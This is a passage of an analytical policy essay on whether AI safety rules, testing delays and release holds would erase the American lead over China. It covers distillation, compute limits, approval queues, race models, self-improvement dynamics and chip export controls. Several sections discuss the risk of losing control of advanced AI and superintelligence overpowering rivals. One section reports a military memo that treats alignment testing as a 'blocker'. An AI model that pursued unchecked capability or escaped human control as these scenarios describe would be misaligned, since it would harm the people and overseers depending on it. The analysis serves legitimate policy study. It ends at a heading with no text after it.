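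American companies began to close off distillation in 2026, and early results suggest that this had an effect. Anthropic says its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with Z.ai's plans said in November that such safeguards had helped delay the company's next flagship model. This is one anonymous account, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

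New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect the same month, so it will be hard to separate the two causes from now on. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan said that losing distillation would be felt sooner, in updates to existing models, while losing rented compute would hurt the large training runs behind flagship releases.

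### Limiting compute and delaying releases

A slowdown can mean limiting the compute that American labs use or requiring them to hold finished models back for testing. These two measures affect the lead quite differently.

A limit on compute slows the American frontier itself, while Chinese labs can still learn from every model as soon as it comes out. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so in the Institute for Progress's calculation each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If American labs gave up half their compute, the 13-month lead that they would have without drafting would shrink to 9.75 months. The actual lead would be 3.25 months if drafting still closed 6.5 months of that lead, or about five months if it closed half. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits of this kind would take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. Giving up three-quarters of the compute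 could eliminate the lead if drafting still closed 6.5 months. A cap that held American compute still while China's grew would shrink the lead further every month.

A release delay lets American labs keep working at full speed, while Chinese labs get nothing new to copy until the delay ends. Suppose Chinese labs can match an American model 6.5 months after its release by copying from it, or 13 months after its completion without copying. If an American lab finishes a model in January and holds it for three months of testing, Chinese labs get access in April and match it in mid-October instead of mid-July. Users still see a 6.5-month lead between the public models, but the time from the American lab finishing its model to Chinese labs matching it grows to 9.5 months.

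The table repeats this for longer delays. The last column instead shows the result if the delay does not slow the Chinese labs at all, perhaps because they steal the model or learn what they need in other ways.

| Months held back | Chinese match, months after completion | Lead between public models, in months | Same lead if the delay doesn't slow China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
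| 3 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 13 | 1 | −5.5 |

If Chinese labs need access to American models, a delay of up to 6.5 months does not shorten the public lead. After that, they are better off working alone, and each further month of delay shortens the lead by a month. This example is simplified, because Chinese labs draw on many models at once and can keep learning from old ones. But it shows why it is wrong to subtract every month of testing from the lead.

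The benefit of holding a model back also shrinks as distillation gets harder. If American companies stopped distillation completely, holding a model back would deprive Chinese labs of little. Each month of testing would then shorten the public lead by nearly a month, but the lead would start at around 13 months instead of 6.5.

How long the American lead would survive a complete halt depends on the forward-looking gap, which is the time China would need to catch up. The usual estimates of China's lag measure what scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap, or how long ago American models reached China's present level. The forward-looking gap could be longer if Chinese labs had no new American models to learn from. On ChinaTalk's figures, China would need between 6.5 and 13 months to catch up with a United States that had stopped, so a two-year halt would still lose the lead.

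### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

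The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a much smaller amount, a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The figures differ mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can use whatever the researchers have learned by the time it starts. Amodei was describing the delay to one training run, while Lifland was estimating the delay to what AI can do. Lifland's measure is more relevant to the national lead, and two or three days is between 1% and 2% of a lead of 6.5 months.

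A company that holds back a model can still lose ground to American competitors. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Any customers who moved to OpenAI during those months would have hurt Anthropic without helping China.

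### Delays that compound

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. These waits would recur with every new model, and they apply to the research that could speed up AI progress the most.

If a new model doubles the speed of AI research, a lab that uses it does in two months what used to take four. A lab that has to wait does half as much in that time, and then also gets the next, even faster model later. This is why people who expect AI to automate AI research worry so much about small delays.

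Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal with the AI Futures Project's model of this process. In the model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays compound to between two and three times the length of a single wait. Their growth is limited because researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

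If none of this slowed China, losing 126 days would use up almost two-thirds of a 6.5-month lead, a serious loss and much larger than any in Alexander's estimate. That figure is an upper limit in one respect, because Chinese labs would have to wait longer for better American models to copy, and they have far less compute for automated research. But the forecast models a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development*, the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, partly because of AI itself. Estimates based on past growth in capabilities may therefore become outdated quickly.

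Followers may also benefit. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distill, just as AI is beginning to speed up research. The Chinese developer MiniMax already says its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

A longer lead would leave room for longer delays. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12–24 months if they closed the gaps in chip controls and stopped distillation. But it is unclear how much lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and getting no clear answer. Someone who cannot name a sufficient lead will object to any delay, whether China is six months or two years behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.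 No plausible American lead is that long, so the cost premise is correct about a slowdown of that length if China doesn't join it.

### A line of models waiting for approval

David Sacks objects to proposals for a regulator that would test and approve models before release. In August 2026 he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for long lines, and predicted that it would "slow us down horribly". He pointed out that the federal drug and aviation agencies can take years to approve a product, and concluded that "China's gonna win if we do this", as Freedom Bunker reports.

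Sacks is right that lines can get long suddenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to approval is 1/(*m* − *n*) years, where *m* is the number of models the agency can test in a year and *n* is the number that companies submit. If an agency can test 26 models a year and receives 13, approval takes four weeks on average. If it receives 24, approval takes 26 weeks, even though the agency can still test them all. Doubling its capacity would cut that average to about two weeks. A sensible testing law could therefore fail because the agency has too few testers.

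The history of drug approval shows that a regulator can become much faster. Abiri cites research showing that the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months, even as the number of approvals rose. The reform charged drug companies fees to pay for reviewers and set target dates for decisions. But 9.9 months is still longer than the whole American lead in AI, so a drug-style review for every frontier model would erase that lead if it held up American progress but not China's.

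Whether waiting for approval would slow American AI development depends on what the agency approves. If companies need permission only to release a model, they can develop the next one while they wait, and the delay deprives Chinese labs of new models to copy. If they need permission to train a model or use it internally, the delay slows the frontier directly. Amodei's proposal would let the government block models at either stage, so Sacks's objection applies more to blocking training or internal use than to blocking release.

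Regulation has delayed Chinese companies too. Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, came out about six months late because of a mandatory security assessment, according to research that Abiri cites. Once the paperwork was standardized, most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks.

### State laws and small companies

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for large technology companies, counted 1,134 state bills on AI in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that overriding the states' differing AI laws would improve the federal budget by $600 billion over ten years.

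Cheaper federal contracts would account for $39 billion of this. CCIA assumed that uniform rules would increase professional services firms' use of AI by 20%. It multiplied this by a 15% productivity gain from AI tools to get a 3% saving, which it applied to $1.3 trillion of spending. The 20% is debatable, but the method is reasonable.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, which CCIA estimated by a much worse method. It took a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It then credited the entire increase to preemption, in effect assuming that AI will add nothing to the economy if state laws remain. If state laws would prevent a tenth of the gain, the same calculation gives $56 billion. In another version of the estimate, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put the total at up to $269 billion.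 The true figure could be well above zero, but the $600 billion estimate is not good evidence of its size.

Also, CCIA's estimate concerns how quickly businesses adopt AI, not how quickly American labs improve their best models, so it doesn't measure the lead. The same is true of a study of Colorado's AI law cited by Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, which projected that the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of the law. That law requires institutions that use AI in decisions, such as schools and employers, to assess whether it discriminates. Alexander, who thinks safety rules cost almost nothing, is much more worried about laws like this one, because they apply to thousands of ordinary users of AI and because China hopes to win through applications. People who care about competition in applications have a fair complaint against Colorado's law, but that complaint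 doesn't apply to requiring OpenAI to test its models.

Another concern is the cost to small developers. The $25 million that Alexander allowed for testing would be a quarter of the cost of a $100 million training run. A critic of state laws argues in Lawfare that the public misses out on new tools when new firms have no clear path to frontier technology, and that slowing innovation now also slows later progress, because innovations build on each other. Sacks suspects that large companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford.

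Lawmakers can deal with much of this by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A threshold like that exempts a start-up until it trains a very large model, and testing such a model costs little compared with the chips needed to train it.

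### Whether regulation slows innovation in general

Abiri argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. The opposing view is that rules create a lot of drag, which he confusingly calls the "low drag assumption". His evidence comes from several industries and varies in quality.

Work by the legal scholar Anu Bradford is the most relevant to Senator Cruz's comparison with Europe. Bradford accepts that Europe's privacy law imposes costs, particularly on smaller firms, but she attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. If she is right, the United States could adopt some European-style rules without ending up with a technology industry as small as Europe's.

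Abiri also describes Britain's "regulatory sandbox", in which financial companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. It cut the time needed for authorization by 40%, and the funding of participating firms rose by 15%. These results are encouraging, but the 40% is a comparison with the same regulator's ordinary process, so it doesn't show that regulation is faster than no regulation. Abiri presents a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth as early evidence about AI rules, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

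Abiri also acknowledges evidence that regulation can be costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by over $50 billion a year. Nine in ten small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

Abiri relies most on environmental regulation. The economist Michael Porter proposed that strict but flexible environmental standards can make companies innovate enough to offset the cost of complying. Abiri writes that a review of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation". Dechezleprêtre and Sato, whose review he also cites, are more cautious. They found that regulation can encourage innovation in cleaner technologies and that its effects on competitiveness are generally small, which is still evidence against the view that rules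 always cripple an industry.

AI rules resemble environmental ones in some ways. Lawmakers can set a goal, such as a model that does not help anyone make a bioweapon, and let companies find the cheapest way to reach it. This would probably lead to better methods of testing and securing models, and customers may prefer models they can trust. But this innovation would be in safety, while the premise that restrictions would erase much of the American lead is about how quickly models become more capable. California's zero-emission vehicle rules helped create a market for electric cars, the product the state wanted. A duty to test AI does not create a market for more powerful AI in the same way.

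Foreign carmakers also had to obey California's rules if they wanted to sell cars there, whereas a Chinese lab can train a model without selling anything in the United States. And carmakers had years to develop better batteries. An AI developer that needed three years to make up for the burden of a rule through better methods would start with a lead of about six months.

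## Whether being first is worth the risks of racing

The fourth premise of the rivalry argument is that losing the lead would be worse than the harms that restrictions prevent. A Chinese lead could mean anything from lost software sales to permanent subjection, and the harms of racing range from more fraud to human extinction. People who disagree about the premise often have different outcomes in mind.

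### The case that the first country wins everything

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, argued for being first in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, and that the country that had them would soon have weapons decades ahead of everyone else's. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead was.

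The comparison depends on how fast progress would be. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military advances in less than a decade, or roughly ten times the usual pace. At ten times the usual pace, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of weapons development, and the present lead of about six and a half months would be worth a little over five years. That would be a useful advantage, but much smaller than the coalition's over Iraq. The present lead would be worth 20 years only if progress ran at about 37 times its usual pace. Aschenbrenner does say that "mere months" could be decisive if AI improves itself very rapidly, so his case for today's lead depends on his fastest scenario.

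Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power by using better sensors to find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods. Nobody can test either forecast today. But an attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying every warhead, since a strike that destroyed 99% of 200 warheads would still leave two.

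Aschenbrenner also fears that AI would make repression permanent and let it spread from China. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or join a coup. Robot police that obeyed a single leader would remove that danger, and other AI systems would check every citizen for signs of dissent. A government with those tools might never fall, and with military dominance it could impose its rule abroad. Aschenbrenner points to China's mass surveillance and its detention of a million Uyghurs, but says he does not know what China's leaders intend.

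The threat of totalitarian rule may be the most serious part of the case for racing, because such rule could last forever. But much AI-enabled repression does not require a lead. A model half a year behind the best can read messages and flag dissidents, so an American lead does not protect people from this in China, or in countries whose governments buy Chinese systems. The lead matters more for preventing conquest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, but adds that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

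Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead makes AI safer because the leader can "cash in" part of it. With a two-year lead, the United States could delay for six months at a critical point to make sure it could control its systems. A two-month lead would leave no room for that. Although this is a good reason to want a lead, it does little to justify opposing every delay, because he wants the lead so that the United States can delay for safety work.

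### Technologies that nobody won

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander doubts that most technologies have winners. Electricity, cars and computers made Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates rich, but they barely changed the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, where a country that trails has a slightly worse version. Even the American nuclear monopoly, which began in 1945, did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb by 1949.

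Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge is especially hard to keep from competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too, even before they steal anything.

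Arbel and Tokson also discuss stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, as technologies in which leads have lasted for decades. They explain that both depend on factories, huge investments and practical skills that are hard to copy, whereas AI ideas spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. This argument is convincing for algorithms but less so for AI as a whole, because frontier models also need advanced chips. DeepSeek could match o1's approach in four months, but China still has far less compute. The part of the American lead that rests on chips and factories may well last, but a duty to test models would not weaken it.

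Abiri relies on figures showing how quickly the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. On a ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri concludes that countries are accepting permanent risks for temporary benefits.

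But the gap has not closed. By other measures, the best Chinese models still trail by about half a year, as they have on average since 2023. Each American model loses its advantage within months, but American companies have kept the lead by releasing better ones. Both facts may matter little for selling software. For military purposes, a succession of six-month advantages could be valuable if each one let the United States repair its own weaknesses or exploit a rival's before the rival caught up. Abiri accepts that even one year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it let a country secure its critical infrastructure or make breakthroughs in defense.

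### What self-improvement would have to do

The strongest argument for a lasting advantage rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Alexander makes an exception for this scenario, writing that if AI suddenly redesigned itself into something vastly more capable, the United States could go to sleep six months behind China and wake up to find that China had fusion power and starships.

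A common way to model the process is to suppose that a system's capability, *A*, grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*,

where *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Suppose that China follows exactly the same path as the United States, six and a half months later. What happens to the gap then depends on *r*:

- If *r* is less than 1, the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's shrinks toward 1.
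- If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential and the multiple stays the same. With capability doubling every six months, the leader would always be about 2.1 times as capable.
- If *r* is greater than 1, growth speeds up until the equation gives infinite capability on a definite date, and the multiple grows without limit as that date approaches. For *r* = 2, the leader is twice as capable when the date is 6.5 months away, 7.5 times as capable a month before it, and 14 times as capable two weeks before it.

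Arbel and Tokson write that self-improvement would need exponential returns to give a durable advantage. In a simple model, exponential growth only preserves the gap between the leader and its rivals, and growth has to be faster than exponential to widen it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names self-improvement as the one factor that could make growth that fast.

It is uncertain whether *r* will exceed 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a model in which AI does the research and the amount of compute is fixed. In that model, *r* exceeds 1 only if the gain from having more AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Ord adds that, however large each improvement is, capability cannot approach infinity on a definite date unless the time needed to build each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly toward zero. Growth could still be faster than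 exponential for a while, and Ord thinks self-improvement would widen the gap with a rival a few months behind.

Even a very wide gap could be brief. In the calculation above, China is always six and a half months behind, so it goes through its own explosion six and a half months later. If progress then levels off at some physical limit, China catches up. It could catch up sooner if knowledge leaks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and advances through both its own research and what spreads from the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that even a brief burst of self-amplifying progress can leave a durable lead. But its simulations compare AI that improves itself with AI that doesn't, and a serious rival would use self-improvement too.

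A lead of a few months would become permanent only if self-improvement were faster than exponential over a wide range of capability and the leader kept its methods and models from leaking. The leader would also have to turn better software into weapons, factories or some other form of power within those few months, then use that power to stop its rival from catching up. Arbel and Tokson say that stopping China would mean conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They argue that American officials should say so openly if this is what they mean by "winning".

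Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that being much stronger may not be enough for a country to impose its will. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. But Mateusz is asking whether a country could impose its values by morally acceptable means. A government willing to kill on an enormous scale would find domination easier, so the argument is less reassuring about a ruthless Chinese government than about an American one. Mateusz also points out that AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to give either side reliable control of the world, in which case the catastrophe could come before either side gains that control.

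### How racing raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why competitors might neglect safety. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

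Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Cutting precautions makes a team more likely to win but also makes its victory more dangerous. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the two effects balance for *n* teams when

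safety = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. So teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they fear each other more. They take more precautions when *µ* is high, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The table shows the chance of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give when *µ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
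|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, while a team that knows nothing takes moderate precautions. This does not mean that inspections would be harmful, because the teams in the model have no agreement to inspect, and inspectors could give each side a reason to trust the other.

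The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow development and that the contest ends when the first AI is built. If Alexander's claim about most technologies also holds for AI, the second assumption is false, and the pressure to skip precautions is weaker.

In the model, a leader that knows it is far ahead takes more precautions, which supports Aschenbrenner on one point. But the leader's caution depends on its gap over the second team, which may also be American. If Anthropic is a few weeks behind OpenAI, a wide American lead over China gives OpenAI little room for caution.

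In this model, a disaster can never be worse than a hated rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit for two countries that can either race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. If both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing serves each one's own interest. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe the catastrophe has to be for pausing to make sense. The temptation to race is greatest when the two countries are almost level. The team includes two people from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can change the 15% and work out the consequences themselves.

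*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* names three dangers for the United States: it could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. A race might lead governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, leaving people less time to correct a mistake. It might also tempt a government to attack if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. According to the paper, such an attack may be unlikely, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Even so, the possibility makes Aschenbrenner's plan look incomplete. He wants the United States to pull ahead and then offer China a deal, but China might attack before the offer comes.

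On loss of control, the paper argues that racing takes time and resources away from safety research and makes cooperation on it harder. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Schmidt and Wang have both used competition with China to argue for faster AI development, so the warning does not come only from people who were against racing from the start.

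Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has stated the opposite view most directly. In a January 9, 2026 memorandum from what the administration calls the Department of War (2026), he told military leaders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The passage, headed "Speed Wins", is about military AI, not civilian regulation. Hegseth also ordered that the armed forces be able to use new models within 30 days of public release, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not written into law. He listed testing and evaluation among the possible "blockers". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he says the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

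The memorandum does not estimate either risk, and whether being first is worth it probably depends on how the AI is used. An imperfect program for ordering spare parts may well be better than waiting a year for a perfect one, but an imperfect targeting program could kill the wrong people, including American troops. Later policy gives this danger more weight. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a subsequent presidential memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

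### Weighing one loss against the other

The earlier comparison set *p* × *V*, the increase in the chance of a Chinese lead times how bad that lead would be, against *H*, the harm that a restriction prevents. For a restriction meant to prevent a disaster, *H* is also a chance times a cost. Let *d* be the amount by which the restriction lowers the chance of disaster, and *D* how bad the disaster would be. The restriction is worth it when

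*d* × *D* > *p* × *V*.

Suppose a rule would lower the chance of disaster from 5% to 4% but raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 22%. Because the second change is twice as large as the first, the rule is worth it only if the disaster would be more than twice as bad as the Chinese lead. *Racing to the Precipice* uses "enmity" for how bad a rival's win is relative to a disaster, so this condition corresponds to an enmity below 0.5.

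People who favor speed usually put *V* close to *D* or above it. In a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the team that favored speed argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk. If *D* is no greater than *V*, the rule in the example fails, and a rule that raised the chance of a Chinese lead by two points would have to lower the chance of disaster by at least two points. Hegseth's sentence can also support this conclusion if he thinks imperfect alignment is unlikely to cause a disaster, which would make *d* tiny.

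Arbel and Tokson put *V* much lower, since they expect a lead to bring only small, temporary benefits, and they count extinction among the possible disasters. Extinction would kill Americans and Chinese alike, so it is hard to see how merely coming second could be half as bad as that. Someone who thinks life under permanent totalitarian rule would hardly be worth living might consider such rule half as bad. But then *p* has to be the chance that a restriction leads to such rule, which is much smaller than the chance that China leads for a while.

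Aschenbrenner's argument about safety affects how *d* should be measured. If a restriction tightens the race, both countries may take fewer precautions, so *d* should be the net change in the chance of disaster. If the rule in the example lowers the chance of an American accident by one and a half points and a tighter race adds half a point, the net fall is the one point assumed above. If the tighter race added a full point, the net fall would be only half a point, and the disaster would have to be more than four times as bad as a Chinese lead for the rule to be worth it. If it added two points, the rule would make a disaster more likely and would not be worth it at any value of *D*. This is probably the best reply that people who fear both China and uncontrolled AI can make, but they would need to show that the rule tightens the race that much. A rule that shortens the lead by a few days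 is unlikely to have that effect.

Alexander objects that people often take *V* from one future and *D* from another. They assume that AI is an ordinary technology when they dismiss the danger, then assume that it will decide who rules the world when they explain why America must win. If AI is ordinary, a Chinese lead resembles a lead in making cars. If AI suddenly becomes superintelligent, the lead could matter enormously, but so could failing to control the AI, because its makers would have little chance to find and correct mistakes. People who are unsure which future is coming should estimate all four terms for each one and weight the results by how likely each future seems.

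Alexander goes further, arguing that even in the second future it would hardly matter whether Xi or an American president was in charge, since there would be enough wealth for everyone. This is less convincing, because a ruler who wants obedience may not be satisfied by wealth, and Alexander concedes that a lot depends on the ruler not being a sadist.

### Harms that a lead does not offset

AI is already harming Americans at home. Abiri describes how fraud using cloned voices and AI-written phishing messages now causes millions of dollars in losses. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread online. Abiri also cites a 2024 investigation that found 154 widely debunked items still on major platforms without labels. He argues that deceiving people has become much easier, while checking what is true has not.

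For rules against such harms, *H* does not depend on a small chance of disaster. A rule that prevents $100 million of fraud a year has that benefit whoever leads in AI, because a retiree who sends money to a scammer using a cloned voice loses the same amount whether the best Chinese model is six months behind or ahead.

Better AI may help to catch the fraud, as Andreessen expects, but a bank that wants to detect cloned voices needs a good detector, whether or not China has a better one. A duty to label synthetic voices, like a ban on sexual deepfakes, would barely slow frontier development, so *p* would be close to zero.

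## Rivalry as a reason to restrict AI

A restriction can also make a Chinese lead less likely, which makes *p* negative. Anyone who fears that lead then has a reason to support the restriction, even if it prevents no other harm. American officials have reasoned this way about export controls since 2022. Others apply the same reasoning to security and testing rules, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei applied it to slowing down AI.

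### Selling chips or withholding them

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, citing China's use of such technology for weapons and surveillance. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) calls this a decisive shift, because earlier controls had targeted particular companies, while these targeted the computing power behind frontier AI.

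Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just under the limits. DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models. The department tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it began requiring a license for the H20, another chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock.

Nvidia and David Sacks would rather have China depend on American chips than go without them. If Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, their engineers write software for Nvidia's chips, and Huawei loses revenue it would spend on improving its own. Sacks made a similar case about the rest of the world in 2025, when he attacked a Biden rule that limited chip sales to most countries. He complained that the rule ran to almost 200 pages and made it harder for even close partners to adopt American technology. The Trump administration scrapped the rule.

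People who would withhold the chips reply that a chip sold to China adds to China's compute at once, while any dependence takes years to matter. Nvidia can also sell nearly all its chips outside China, so a chip that goes to a Chinese lab is one an American lab doesn't get.

Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 has weakened the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips. China seems determined to make its own chips whether or not it can buy Nvidia's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China, says that Beijing launched its main programs for chip independence years before the American controls. It also cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow those programs.

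American policy in late 2026 is a compromise between the two camps. Chinese companies may buy the H200 under license, but the November rules make it harder for them to use chips remotely. Anthropic had complained in May that export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. At the time, Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers. According to the blogger thezvi, Amodei backs the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts, which would tighten chip controls further.

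### Whether the controls slowed China

Anthropic says executives at leading Chinese labs have named the shortage of compute as a chief constraint and blamed export controls for it. This is fairly good evidence that the controls work, since complaining about them encourages Americans to keep them. Anthropic also cites an analysis in which Huawei's computing output, as a share of Nvidia's, halves between 2026 and 2027 despite heavy state support.

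Critics of the controls argue that scarcity has made Chinese labs more inventive. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They counted how often developers "forked" projects related to language models, or made their own copies to work on, around major American policy announcements. Forks of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects, compared with 0.012 for American projects. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted toward topics such as compressing models and running them cheaply.

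Jin and colleagues are right to say only that these changes are associated with the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules and did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers a separate reason to take up open models. The number of forks also doesn't measure how good the resulting models are.

The controls could have both slowed China and made it more efficient, so their net effect depends on which of these was larger. A lab's progress depends roughly on its compute multiplied by how efficiently it uses that compute. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months, so if the controls have halved the compute available to Chinese labs, they account for half of today's lead. To cancel that effect, the shortage would need to have made Chinese labs twice as efficient as they would otherwise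 have been. American labs would also have to fail to copy the improvements, which is unlikely because Chinese labs publish so many of them. Anthropic adds that labs need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

The controls therefore probably slowed China's development of frontier models. They may also have helped China compete for users, since a company that cannot match the best American models has more reason to give its own away. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites data suggesting that some Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks on one tracking platform at around a fifth of the cost of American models. An official who cares mainly about the frontier can accept China gaining users more easily than one who wants the world to build on American AI.

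### Security and testing as protection for the lead

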